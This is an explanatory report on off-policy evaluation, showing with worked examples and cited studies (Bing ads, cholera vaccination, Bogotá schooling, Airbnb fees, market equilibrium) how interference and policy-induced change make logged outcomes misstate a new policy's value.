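# Interference and Performative Effects: Why Logged Outcomes Can Misstate the Value of a New Policy

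## How logged outcomes are used to judge a new policy, and what this assumes

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use records of past decisions to estimate how well a different decision rule, or policy, would work. A hospital can use records of which patients received a drug and which survived to make a first estimate of how a new prescribing rule would perform, without putting patients at risk. An advertising company can use records of which ads it showed and who clicked to evaluate a new rule for choosing ads. These estimates assume that one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes, and that the conditions that produced the records will still hold once the new rule is in use. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment does affect another's outcome. Machine-learning researchers call a policy or prediction performative when using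 it changes the data it is later applied to.

In this literature, a policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. It may be a piece of software or a doctor's settled habit, and it may choose partly at random. The logging policy is the one that was in use when the records were collected. The target policy is the new one, whose value is to be estimated. A policy's value is its average outcome per unit, where a unit is one person, item or case that receives a decision and has an outcome. According to *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026), each line of a usable log records the situation, the action, the probability with which the logging policy chose that action, and the outcome. The log does not contain the outcomes of actions the logging policy did not take.

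The obvious alternative to using logs is to run the new policy on a random part of the traffic and measure the results. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of the ad system behind Microsoft's Bing search engine, points out that such an experiment needs a finished implementation and typically takes a couple of months. Logs already exist, and evaluators can use a single set to compare many candidate policies.

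### Importance weights

For example, a log might contain 1,000 decisions between two actions, A and B. The logging policy chose A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The 800 units that received A had a mean outcome of 5, and the 200 that received B had a mean outcome of 8. The logging policy's value is the average outcome, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6. The proposed target policy would always choose B.

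For each record, divide the probability of the logged action under the target policy by its probability under the logging policy. This ratio is the importance weight. Records of A get a weight of 0 / 0.8 = 0 and drop out. Records of B get 1 / 0.2 = 5, because each of them has to stand in for five units that would receive B under the new policy. The estimate is the weighted sum divided by the number of all records:

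200 × 8 / 0.2 / 1,000 = 8

The same records serve for other targets. A policy that tosses a fair coin between A and B gives the A records a weight of 0.625 and the B records a weight of 2.5, and the estimate comes to 6.5. In general, with *n* records, outcomes *y*, actions *a* and situations *x*, and with π for the target policy and π₀ for the logging policy, the estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

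Inverse propensity weighting works because an action the logging policy takes with probability π₀ appears in about that share of the records, and dividing by π₀ cancels the over- or under-representation. The direct method instead fits a model that predicts the outcome from the situation and the action, then averages its predictions for the actions the target policy would take. Doubly robust estimators combine the two and converge on the right answer if either the action probabilities or the outcome model is correct.

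The estimate is right only if B is still worth 8 when everyone gets it, and this arithmetic cannot establish that. All 200 cases of B were logged while four units out of five received A. Suppose B is a referral to a specialist clinic with a short waiting list. If the new policy refers everyone, the list grows until a referral is worth 4. The new policy then delivers 4, not the estimated 8, and does worse than the old policy, which delivered 5.6.

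### Four assumptions

In *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026) set out the conditions under which logged data determine a policy's value, and describe them as largely standard. In plain terms, these conditions amount to four things to check.

Every action that the target policy might take has to appear in the logs. If the logging policy never takes an action, the weight has a zero in its denominator. Actions that it takes very rarely are a more common problem. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* uses clinicians' records to evaluate an AI policy for dosing a sedative in intensive care. The importance weights were so uneven that 2,531 admissions had an effective sample size of only 3.33. The weighted estimate for the AI policy was −0.475, with a 95% interval from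 −3.197 to 1.222, against 0.283 for the clinicians. A model-based estimate on the same test set favored the AI policy instead, at 0.390 against −0.051 for the clinicians.

Judging a new policy from logged outcomes assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the action and the outcome. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known comparison of kidney-stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, who do better with either treatment. An analyst whose log omits stone size would therefore recommend the worse treatment. Similarly, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) observe in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that the difficulty of a programming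 project may affect both which AI coding assistant a developer picks and whether the assistant's patch works. The problem disappears if the logging policy chooses actions at random with known probabilities.

Judging a new policy from logged outcomes also assumes no interference, meaning that a unit's outcome does not depend on how other units are treated. This assumption is easy to miss because it is implicit in the notation. Whitehouse and colleagues write Y(a) for the outcome a unit would have under action *a*, which omits the actions other units received. (Estimators for contact networks include them.) Bottou and colleagues state the assumption explicitly, calling it an "isolation assumption" by analogy with a sealed system in thermodynamics. They say it holds only up to a point and needs constant scrutiny. They therefore want an ad company to track proxies for user and advertiser satisfaction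 as well as revenue, because the company can easily raise revenue for a while in ways that harm both groups.

The last condition is stationarity, which means that the process that turns actions into outcomes stays the same over time. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) points out that conventional estimators calculate what a policy would have achieved in the past, and that analysts then use that figure as a forecast. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) lists the need for constant policy values and the need for adequate coverage of actions as separate limitations of its method, and gives novelty and fatigue as reasons a treatment's effect might change with repeated exposure. Some changes, such as seasonal ones, happen whatever anyone does. This report is concerned with active non-stationarity, which the policy's own past actions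 cause.

When logs are missing actions or hide causes, they give faulty evidence about outcomes under the logging policy's conditions, and better randomization would fix this. But even flawless logs can misstate the target policy's value, because interference and non-stationarity can make conditions under that policy differ from those in which the logs were collected.

Most research has addressed faults in the logged evidence, and current work still explicitly assumes that outcomes don't change with the policy. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) develop a way for Meta to compare ad-ranking policies when nobody has logged the action probabilities. They train a model to predict clicks, giving more weight to logged cases that resemble what the candidate policies would show, and they bound the error of the resulting estimates. The bound has terms for prediction error where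 the logs give good coverage, for ads that a candidate would show but the logs barely contain, and for the finite sample size. It has no term for outcomes that change with the policy, because the set-up assumes that the chance of a click, given the user and the ad, is the same whichever policy matched them. The paper repeats this assumption among its limitations. It is probably a fair approximation for a small change to a ranking formula.

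### The response term

A simple identity keeps the two kinds of problem apart:

value of the target policy in its own world = its value in the logged world + the response term

The target policy's value in the logged world is the expected outcome for one unit if the target policy chose that unit's action while the logging policy still chose everyone else's and the environment stayed the same. The response term is the change in value that results from applying the target policy to everyone and giving people, prices and institutions time to react. Let *w*₀ be the logged world and *w*_π the world that the target policy brings about. Then V(π, *w*_π) = V(π, *w*₀) + R(π), where R(π) = V(π, *w*_π) − V(π, *w*₀) is the response term. This identity is true by definition, but it helps clarify which quantity a given method estimates. In the clinic example, the value in the logged world is 8 and the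 response term is −4, so the policy delivers 4. The response term can also be positive, as when each vaccination also protects the neighbours.

Earlier work makes the same split in particular settings. Bottou and colleagues derive a formula for how a measure such as revenue changes when a search engine slightly alters its scoring of ads. One part is the direct effect with all bids held fixed. The other is the sum of the effects of each advertiser's change in bid. They warn that the formula leaves out advertisers who were not bidding but might start. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) breaks a policy's value into factors, one of which is the probability of the features that people present to the decision-maker. This factor has the policy as a subscript because people change their features in response to the policy, and the decision-maker has no control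 over how. The theory of performative prediction generalizes this with a distribution map, from the deployed model to the data it will receive.

Ordinary off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's value only in the world where the data were logged, though it can do that very well. In the Bing study, the researchers multiplied the reserves, the minimum scores an ad needs for the prominent positions on a page, by a random factor that mostly lay between 0.52 and 1.74. They collected 22 million result pages over five weeks and reweighted them to predict the number of ads, clicks and revenue per page at other reserve levels. When they lowered the reserves by about 18% on a separate slice of traffic, the measurements closely matched the predictions. But they had asked how the system would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", and they designed the test to match that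 question by assigning page views to slices one at a time, regardless of the user. An advertiser deciding what to bid would have seen results from all the slices mixed together and had little reason to react to any one of them.

The check at Meta has a similar limit. Malmir and colleagues compared their estimates with the click rates of six policies that each served a share of live traffic. The estimators that applied importance weights to the outcomes came within roughly 2 to 4 percent of those rates on average. Because all six policies ran side by side, the comparison did not measure how a complete switch to one of them would have affected advertisers' behaviour.

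More data from the same logging policy does not remove this error. Suppose that in the A/B example the outcomes of B have a standard deviation of 2. The weighted estimate then has a standard error of about 0.53 with 1,000 records and about 0.053 with 100,000. The interval narrows around 8, but the response term is still −4. The usual diagnostics do not reveal the error either. Bottou and colleagues divide their uncertainty into a part that comes from too few records and a part that comes from too little exploration of alternatives, and both can be tiny while the response term is large. Missing actions and hidden causes also leave errors that more logs of the same kind do not remove. Randomizing each decision more evenly would fix those errors, but it would leave the response term unmeasured, because there would still be no record of outcomes when everyone receives B.

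### When the target policy is an AI's

People who oversee an AI system often cannot follow how it arrived at a proposal, so an attractive alternative is to ask whether similar proposals lead to good outcomes. Before deployment, the records that could answer this come from people or weaker systems. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, examine a prominent medical case, the OVISS study of more than 14,000 patients, in which an AI policy learned when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. Off-policy evaluation on clinicians' past decisions projected lower mortality, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91), but trials of drugs of this class have found only weak evidence of any effect on deaths. Murray and colleagues focus on hidden causes and do not calculate a response term. They find that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole benefit if it were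 associated with both treatment and outcome by 46% each. They accept off-policy evaluation as a way to generate hypotheses, but not as a replacement for testing the model prospectively. The response term may well be small in this case, since giving one patient vasopressin has little effect on other patients.

The same issue arises with language models, because new versions arrive faster than people can rate their answers. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) therefore evaluates newer models with human ratings of older models' answers. Importance weights fail here because the probability of an answer is a product over its word-pieces, so small differences multiply. If the new model gives each of 500 word-pieces a probability 2% lower than the old one did, the weight of the whole answer is about 0.00004. *OTROPE* instead matches answers by meaning. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for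 Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on logs from other models' runs to estimate a new agent's performance without letting it act.

These methods repair gaps in coverage. OTROPE assumes that the human rating of a given answer is the same whichever model wrote it. Jin and Syrgkanis state the corresponding condition as a numbered assumption: given the context, the output and the user's state, outcomes follow the same distribution in the logs, in the randomized experiment and after the intervention. This is reasonable for a summary that one reader sees once, but much less so for an AI system that will set prices, screen job applicants or place ads for a whole market, because the logs then include other people's adjustments to the old policy. For example, the bids in an ad company's logs are those that advertisers found worthwhile under the old rules. An AI policy evaluated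 on those logs gets credit for bids that its own rules may cause advertisers to withdraw.

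## When one person's treatment changes another person's outcome

Vaccination is a clear example of interference because it also protects people who aren't vaccinated. In 1985, researchers in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh, randomly assigned individuals to one of two oral cholera vaccines or a placebo, and 89,596 people took at least one dose, according to *Herd protection of unvaccinated adults by oral cholera vaccines in rural Bangladesh*. In a later reanalysis of the placebo group, described in *Assessment of Vaccine Herd Protection*, 7 in 1,000 people caught cholera where vaccine coverage in the surrounding area was in the lowest fifth, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 where it was in the highest fifth. Coverage varied partly by chance and partly because more people took part in some places than in others, so other local differences may explain some of the gap. A transmission model cited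 in *Licensed and Recommended Inactivated Oral Cholera Vaccines*, which used information from the trial, predicted that vaccinating about half the population would cut cases by 89% among the unvaccinated and by 93% overall.

The trial assigned treatment at random, but a log of each person's own treatment and outcome would still mislead anyone who used it to forecast the results of a campaign that treated a different share of people.

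### Direct, indirect and global effects

Without interference, a person has one potential outcome for each action, but with interference they have one for each possible list of everyone's treatments. We can write such a list as *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*ₙ), with 1 for treated and 0 for untreated, and person *i*'s outcome as Yᵢ(*z*). For 30 people there are more than a billion possible lists, and running a policy once reveals the outcomes under only one of them.

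The direct effect of treating person *i* is the change in Yᵢ when *z*ᵢ goes from 0 to 1 and the rest of the list stays the same. The indirect effect is the total change in everyone else's outcomes from the same switch. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), a review, defines both as averages over the treatments that other people might receive. The global effect is the average outcome when everyone receives the treatment minus the average when no one does.

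Suppose that an unvaccinated person's risk of cholera is 10 in 1,000 when nobody else is vaccinated and falls linearly to zero as coverage of the others rises to 100%. The vaccine halves whatever risk is left. At coverage *q*, the risk per 1,000 is 10(1 − *q*) for the unvaccinated and 5(1 − *q*) for the vaccinated, and the population average is 10 − 15*q* + 5*q*². The global effect of vaccinating everyone rather than no one is therefore −10 cases per 1,000 people. At 10% coverage, a further 1,000 vaccinations prevent 4.5 cases among the people who get them and 9.5 among everyone else. At 50% coverage, the figures are 2.5 and 7.5. The same vaccine's direct effect has nearly halved because there is less cholera left to prevent.

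Hu, Li and Wager (2021) proved in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* that when each person's treatment is an independent random draw, the direct and indirect effects add up to the rate at which the average outcome changes as everyone's probability of treatment rises slightly. In the example, that rate is the slope of the curve, which is −14 at 10% coverage.

Now suppose the logs come from a policy that vaccinated 10% of people at random, and the target policy would vaccinate 50%. The logs show 9 cases per 1,000 unvaccinated people and 4.5 per 1,000 vaccinated people. Ordinary importance weighting gives each group half the weight and predicts 6.75 cases per 1,000 overall. The true figure at 50% coverage is 3.75, so the response term is −3. Predicting too many cases understates the new policy's benefit. Cases fall by 4.8 per 1,000 from the logged average of 8.55,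 but the analyst forecasts a fall of only 1.8.

According to *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026), the usual comparison of treated and untreated averages still estimates a direct effect, but only one averaged over the treatments that the experiment's own policy assigns. It does not require knowing who affects whom. This average effect has a different value under another policy. An analyst might prefer a direct effect that does not depend on the policy, such as the effect of treating one person when no one else receives treatment, but the data rarely include such cases. If each person has probability *p* of treatment and someone has *d* contacts, the chance that this person is treated and none of the contacts are is *p*(1 − *p*)^*d*. With *p* = 0.5 and ten contacts, that is about 1 in 2,000.

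The global effect is usually even harder to estimate. Estimating it requires some people whose contacts are all treated and others whose contacts are all untreated, but two people who share a contact cannot be in opposite groups. *A Design-Based Minimax Theory for Network Experiments* (Kandiros, Harshaw and Sävje, 2026) derives limits on the precision of the best combination of experiment and estimator. If everyone has ten contacts and few are shared, the paper's upper bound on the squared error is proportional to 10/*n* for the direct effect and to roughly 100/*n* for the global effect, because about 100 people lie within two steps of each person.

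### Reweighting the whole list of treatments

Importance weights can in principle account for interference. *Off-Policy Causal Estimation in Networks* (Loomba and Eckles, 2026) analyzes the drawbacks of this approach when the old and new policies both treat people independently with known probabilities.

Suppose a person's outcome depends in some unknown way on the treatments of ten people, including their own. A weight based only on the person's own treatment corrects for how often the target policy treats that person, but leaves the other nine treated at the logged rate. The correct weight is the probability of the whole combination of ten treatments under the target policy, divided by its probability under the logging policy. If treatments are independent, this is a product of ten ratios. If the logging policy treats 10% of people and the target policy treats 50%, each treated person contributes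 a factor of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each untreated person a factor of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, so a group with five treated members gets a weight of about 165.

The weights have to be that large because the logs contain so few groups like those the target policy would produce. Under the target policy, 62% of groups have five or more treated members, compared with 0.16% in the logs.

Loomba and Eckles measure the distance between the two policies with a policy-shift coefficient for each person:

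Δ = (*q* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

The change in the probability of treatment can be measured in standard deviations of treatment under the logging policy. Moving from 10% to 50% is a change of 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 standard deviations, and the square of that is 1.78. When only one person's treatment matters, this square is also the variance of the weight, which is 5 with probability 0.1 and 0.56 with probability 0.9, and so has a mean of 1.

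With several people, the variance of the full weight is

Var(*w*) = (1 + Δ₁²) × (1 + Δ₂²) × … × (1 + Δₙ²) − 1

For ten people, the variance is 2.78¹⁰ − 1, or about 27,000, and for twenty it is about 750 million. The distance between the policies matters as much as the number of people. If the target policy treated 12% instead of 50%, the variance for ten people would be only 0.045, and the full weights would work well.

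### What an assumption about structure buys

To get usable estimates for policies very different from the logged one, analysts have to assume that most of the list of everyone's treatments does not affect a given person's outcome, or affects it only in simple ways. They often use an exposure mapping, a function that reduces the list to the part that affects that person. If a person has ten neighbours and any pattern of treatment across all eleven people could matter, the exposure can take 2,048 values. If only the person's own treatment and the number of treated neighbours matter, it can take 22.

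Loomba and Eckles give a more general description by writing an outcome as a sum of terms, one for each set of people. The sum includes a baseline, a term for each person's separate contribution, a term for what each pair adds jointly, and so on up to the whole group. An assumption about interference is then a list of the sets whose terms may be nonzero, and the weights have to be right only for those sets. Each set on the list adds the product of its members' squared shifts to the variance of the weight. The following table gives the variance for a move from 10% to 50%. Its last column divides the number of records by one plus the variance of the weights, which is a common rule of thumb.

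| Treatments that may affect the outcome | Variance of the weight | Rough worth of 10,000 independent logged groups |
|---|---|---|
| One person's | 1.78 | 3,600 |
| Ten people's, each separately | 17.8 | 530 |
| Ten people's, separately and in pairs | 160 | 62 |
| Ten people's, in any combination | 27,000 | less than 1 |

The weight in the second row is a sum instead of a ratio of probabilities. It starts at 1, rises by 4 for each treated person and falls by 0.44 for each untreated person, so a group of ten untreated people gets a weight of −3.4. Even with negative weights, the weighted average is right for every outcome in which the ten contributions add up. Loomba and Eckles prove that no other weight with this property has a smaller variance.

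Records of people in one network also provide less information than the same number of independent records, because one person's treatment can affect many outcomes. If each person's estimate shares at least one influential person with *D* other estimates, Loomba and Eckles's bound on the variance grows by a factor of *D* + 1. Ten thousand people in separate groups of ten then provide about as much information as 1,000 independent people. If one person's treatment affects everybody, as it can through a common price, *D* grows with the population and the bound does not shrink with more data.

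### The price of a wrong assumption

If the analyst leaves out a term that does matter, the estimate is biased by

− Σ (strength of the omitted interaction) × (product of its members' shifts Δ)

where the sum runs over all the omitted sets. The strength of an interaction is a property of the world, and the shifts are a property of the two policies. When everyone's probability changes by the same amount, an omitted interaction among *r* people gets multiplied by Δ to the power *r*. For small shifts this factor vanishes quickly, which is why the same wrong assumption can be harmless for a policy close to the logged one and serious for a distant one.

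The vaccine example contains interactions between pairs of people, since each person's vaccination prevents fewer cases when others are vaccinated too. An analyst who assumes that effects add up will extrapolate in a straight line from the slope at 10% coverage. This gives 2.95 cases per 1,000 at 50% coverage, where the true figure is 3.75, and 7.15 at 20% coverage, where the true figure is 7.20. The increase in coverage from 10% to 20% is a quarter of the increase from 10% to 50%, but the error is a sixteenth as large, at 0.05 instead of 0.8. An analyst who ignores interference altogether makes errors of 3.0 at 50% coverage and 0.9 at 20%, which shrink only roughly in proportion to the increase in coverage.

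A richer model of interference reduces bias but increases variance, and the right compromise depends on how far the target policy is from the logs. Loomba and Eckles simulated a network of 1,000 people with four contacts each on average, half of them treated. Weights that allowed any interaction among neighbours gave estimates that were right on average but became unstable for policies that treated a share far from 50%. Simpler weights gave precise estimates, but these were biased when the real effects were not additive. Loomba and Eckles suggest that analysts state a limit on the strength of the omitted interactions and report how far the resulting error could grow along the path from the logged policy to the target policy. This is sensible, but analysts need evidence to set the limit, and logs from a single treatment rate contain little information about complex interactions. Experiments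 that vary the treated share are a better source of that evidence.

The results also rely on independent treatments, so they do not directly cover a logging policy that treats whole households together or stops when the budget runs out. One run of a policy is generally not enough to determine the variance of the estimate, so Loomba and Eckles can estimate only an upper bound, which may be wide.

### Households and city districts

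The most common structural assumption is that people fall into separate clusters, such as households or classrooms, and affect one another only within them. *Individualized Policy Evaluation and Learning under Clustered Network Interference* (Zhang and Imai, 2025) evaluates policies that choose which individuals to treat within each cluster. Assuming clusters does not solve the problem by itself, because the weights can still be very large. If the logging policy treats each member independently with probability 0.3, the full weight for a policy that treats everybody in a cluster of 15 is 1/0.3¹⁵, or about 70 million, and the logs may well contain no fully treated cluster of that size.

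Zhang and Imai therefore also assume that effects within a cluster add up. One child's treatment may affect a brother more than a sister, but its effect cannot depend on whether the sister is also treated. Suppose a new policy treats both children in a two-child household, while the logging policy treated each child with probability 0.5. Full weighting gives households with two treated children a weight of 4 and discards the rest. The additive estimator gives weights of 3, 1 and −1 to households with two, one and no treated children, so it also uses data from households that match the new policy only in part.

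The researchers simulated 50 to 800 clusters of 5, 10 or 15 people. When effects were additive, the additive estimator was unbiased and varied far less than full weighting. When they added interactions, the estimator became biased, especially for a policy of treating nobody. Policies chosen with it still did better than those chosen with full weighting or by ignoring interference, because its smaller variance outweighed the bias.

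Zhang and Imai then analysed an experiment in Bogotá that had randomly offered schoolchildren cash for attending at least 80% of the time. The data covered 2,129 students in 1,010 households. They set the cost of treating a child at 25% of the value of full attendance. The policy learned with the additive estimator treated 48% of children and had an estimated value of 0.897, on a scale where full attendance at no cost is 1. The policy learned by ignoring interference treated 12% and had an estimated value of 0.808. It also favoured older grades, whereas the methods that allowed for interference between siblings favoured younger ones. Zhang and Imai computed all of these values with the additive estimator, so the estimates would be wrong if siblings' treatments interact. Full weighting also performed reasonably well here, because most households had only two or three children in the study.

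To use this method, an analyst must know the clusters, have data on many of them, and be confident that treatment in one has little effect on outcomes in another. The simplest version also requires known treatment probabilities. Zhang and Imai give another version for logs where these probabilities are unknown, but it requires that no hidden cause affects both treatment and outcome.

City districts do not form separate clusters, because every district borders others. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Deepsets for Off-policy Evaluation under Spatial or Spatio-temporal Interferences*, study ride-sharing platforms, where a discount in one district raises demand there and draws drivers from the districts around it. Earlier methods averaged the features of neighbouring districts, which can hide important differences between them. If one neighbour has ten drivers too many and another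 has ten too few, their average surplus is zero. Dai and colleagues instead learn the exposure mapping from the data. They train one neural network to transform each neighbour's features before averaging them, and a second to combine the result with the district's own features.

They tested this in a simulated city of 85 hexagonal regions, built from five days of a real platform's records. Their estimators performed well in most settings. The averaging method was erratic, and its mean squared error exceeded 1,000 in one setting with seven days of data and 15 subsidized regions. In simpler simulations where averaging was adequate, it did about as well as their estimators.

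Dai and colleagues still have to know which districts are neighbours. They assume that a district's outcome depends only on its own and its neighbours' features and treatments, and that it doesn't matter which neighbour has which features. In one simulation they broke this last assumption, and their estimator still beat averaging. However, the flexibility requires more data. They prove that for a function of six neighbours with two features each, and an ordinary degree of smoothness, the worst-case squared error shrinks no faster than the fourth root of the sample size grows, so halving the error takes at least 16 times as much data.

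### When nobody knows the network

Often we don't know who affects whom. In *Adaptive Policy Learning Under Unknown Network Interference*, Gleich, Laber and Volfovsky (2026) propose an algorithm that learns the network while choosing treatments. In each round, it draws a plausible network and set of effects given the data so far. It then treats the people whose treatment would do the most good if that draw were true, observes everyone's outcome, and updates its estimates. The algorithm needs a running experiment, so it does not work on a fixed log.

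An algorithm's performance can depend heavily on the form it assumes for treatment effects. In a test with eight people, Gleich and colleagues measured regret, the total shortfall from the best possible treatments, over 2,000 rounds. When interactions between pairs of neighbours were weak, a version of the algorithm that wrongly assumed additive effects had a median regret of 101, compared with 141 for the version with the correct form, because it had 36 parameters to learn instead of 204. When interactions were strong, the additive version's regret rose to 4,358, compared with 134 for the correct version.

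The team also ran the algorithm on the real borrowing network of 63 households in a village, with simulated outcomes. After 10,000 rounds, its regret was about 4.5 times that of an algorithm that was given the network at the start. The learned network was useful, but its errors carried over into the estimated effects. In separate randomized data, the typical error in estimating a global effect of 1.00 was 0.076 with the learned network and 0.004 with the true one.

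Few real settings meet the conditions for this. The experimenter must know the form of the outcome equation and treat the same people repeatedly. The network must also stay fixed, and treatments in one round must not affect outcomes in the next. Gleich and colleagues also prove that, without stronger assumptions about the outcomes, the effort needed to discover the network grows at least in proportion to the number of people.

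An analyst who can neither observe a population's network nor run an experiment there can still report a range of possible policy effects. *Evaluating Policy Effects under Network Interference without Network Information* (2025) presents a method for doing this with results from an experiment in another population. The analyst specifies how much the distribution of the number of contacts could differ between the two populations, and the method gives the lowest and highest policy effects consistent with that limit. The method assumes that people with the same characteristics and exposure respond alike in both populations. It does not directly apply to policies that select people by their individual characteristics or network position, as most targeted policies do.

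## When prices and scarce supply link everyone in a market

Suppose that 1,000 buyers compete for 500 identical flats, and that ten of them get an automated bidding assistant. Eight of the ten win a flat. Of the other 990 buyers, 492 win, just under half. An analyst who compares the two groups concludes that the assistant raises a buyer's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. If all 1,000 buyers then get the assistant, 500 of them still win a flat, and they pay more.

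For example, suppose buyers' own highest bids are spread evenly between £200,000 and £400,000. The 500 highest bidders win, and they all pay the price at which exactly 500 bids are high enough. Without the assistant, that price is £300,000. The assistant adds £60,000 to its user's bid. If only one buyer has it, that buyer wins if their own bid is above £240,000, which is true of 80% of buyers. If everyone has it, every bid rises by £60,000, the ranking of buyers stays the same, and the price rises to £360,000.

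A larger trial does not help. If half of the buyers get the assistant, the price settles at £330,000, and 65% of the users win a flat against 35% of the others, so the gap is still 30 points. Both groups face the same higher price, which lowers each group's win rate by 15 points, and subtracting one rate from the other cancels that loss. The analyst could compare the win rate of buyers without the assistant with their earlier rate of 50%, but many other things can change in a housing market between the two periods.

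Importance weighting gives the same wrong answer. It estimates the value of a policy that gives everyone the assistant as 0.8 flats per buyer. The true value is 0.5, so the response term is −0.3. The assistant has a direct effect of +0.3 and an indirect effect of −0.3, because every additional flat that a user wins is one that somebody else loses. With ten users, the other 990 people lose three flats between them, which nobody would detect.

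The methods for households and contact networks are of little use in a single market, because each buyer's bid slightly affects everyone.

### Interference that runs only through prices

*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2023) handles an unknown network by borrowing an assumption from economics, that people affect one another only by moving market prices. A person's outcome then depends only on their own treatment and the price, so the exposure mapping reduces a list of 1,000 treatments to those two things. The paper also assumes that prices balance supply and demand, and that the market is so large that no participant moves a price noticeably. Together, these assumptions exclude buyers who copy their friends, sellers with market power, and pricing algorithms that react to each other.

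As with other kinds of interference, a standard randomized trial still estimates a direct effect, in this case the one at the price that prevails during the trial. (The usual confidence interval can be too wide or too narrow, because chance movements in the price affect everybody at once.) The indirect effect depends on three other quantities. Two of them involve excess demand, which is the amount that people want to buy at a given price minus the amount that people want to sell:

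indirect effect = − (effect of price on outcomes) × (effect of treatment on excess demand) / (effect of price on excess demand)

Excess demand falls when the price rises, so the denominator is negative, which is why the formula has a minus sign. A treatment that makes people want to buy more therefore pushes the price up until the extra demand is gone. At a fixed price, the bidding assistant adds 0.3 flats of demand per user. Each £1,000 increase in price reduces demand by 0.005 flats per buyer. If everyone gets the assistant, the price has to rise by 0.3 / 0.005 = 60 thousand pounds. Each £1,000 increase also lowers a buyer's chance of winning by 0.005, so the indirect effect on winning is 60 × −0.005 = −0.3.

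The direct and indirect effects do not always cancel. In a small trial, users of the assistant spend £90,000 more per head than other buyers, because the share who buy a flat at £300,000 is 30 percentage points higher among them. The indirect effect on spending is −£60,000 per head. The global effect is the remaining £30,000 per head, because half of all buyers end up paying £60,000 more.

As in the vaccine example, the direct and indirect effects add up to a slope. Their sum equals the global effect if that slope stays constant from nobody treated to everybody treated, as it does in the flat example because the bids are evenly spread. Otherwise, the sum is only a first-order approximation of the global effect.

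Munro and colleagues show the size of the problem in a simulated market for freelance work, where suppliers' costs and customers' valuations are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Suppliers take a job if the price exceeds their cost, but only 30% take a second job, even though it would pay. A reminder raises this share to 70%. Its direct effect on a supplier's revenue is about 0.227. But reminders also increase supply, which reduces excess demand and lowers the price, and the estimated indirect effect is −0.173. If all suppliers get a reminder instead of none, the price falls from 1.43 to 1.37 and revenue per supplier rises only from 0.81 to 0.86. This gain is very close to the sum of the two estimated effects, 0.054, so the trial's estimate of 0.227 is several times too large.

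### Finding the missing part with small price changes

An ordinary trial can't show how people respond to the price, because everyone in it faces the same one. Munro and colleagues therefore randomize the price as well as the treatment. The platform adds a small fee to the price for a random half of the participants and subtracts the same amount for the other half. These changes average out to zero, so in a large market the overall price stays the same. Comparing the two halves gives two of the three quantities in the formula, the effects of price on outcomes and on excess demand. Comparing treated and untreated participants gives the third, the effect of the treatment on excess demand, provided that the platform records what people buy and sell.

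The price changes must be small to avoid disturbing the market, so the differences they produce are also small. If half of the flat buyers pay £1,000 extra and the other half get £1,000 off, 49.5% of the first group win a flat, compared with 50.5% of the second. With 1,000 buyers, the standard error of that difference is about 3 percentage points, which is too large for the experiment to detect a 1-point difference reliably. With a million buyers, it is 0.1 points. The method suits large online platforms that already charge individual fees, but even there the indirect effect is always estimated less precisely than the direct effect.

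An ordinary trial is enough to evaluate a new policy that doesn't change the price. If the target policy treats different people from the logging policy but has the same total effect on supply and demand, the price stays the same, so prices add nothing to the response term. Munro and colleagues derive the best policy of this kind, which treats people whose own outcomes improve a lot relative to how much treating them shifts supply and demand.

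They try it on data from PROGRESA, a Mexican cash-transfer programme that began in randomly chosen communities in 1998. The aim is to raise farm income without using more land than random assignment would. In households not used to fit the rule, it raised estimated farm income per household member by 2.27 (standard error 0.44) compared with random assignment, and land use hardly changed. For this illustration, they had to assume that households affect one another only through the land market, which is a strong assumption for cash payments. The result is still helpful for off-policy evaluation, because an analyst who can choose among target policies can look for good ones that would not move the market, and can trust the logs more for those.

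### A measurement at Airbnb

Firms rarely measure how much of a trial's estimate comes from interference. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured it at Airbnb with a meta-experiment, which compares two ways of running an experiment. The treatment charged guests a higher booking fee than the control did.

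They first sorted listings into clusters of up to 1,000 that guests tended to look at in the same search session. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned the high or low fee to each listing separately, and in the rest they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee. When fees vary within a cluster, a guest can switch from an expensive listing to a cheap one. If the whole cluster has the same fee, most of the guest's alternatives carry it too, as they would if Airbnb changed the fee everywhere.

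The meta-experiment covered about 2.6 million listings over six days in March 2019. The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing with listing-by-listing assignment and by 0.277 with cluster assignment. (Airbnb had the researchers multiply all bookings by an undisclosed constant, so only the ratio is meaningful.) The difference is 19.76% of the first estimate, plus or minus 9.06 percentage points, which the reported standard errors suggest is a 95% interval. Holtz and colleagues treat this figure as a lower bound on the bias from interference, because the cluster estimate still contains some interference from guests comparing listings in different clusters.

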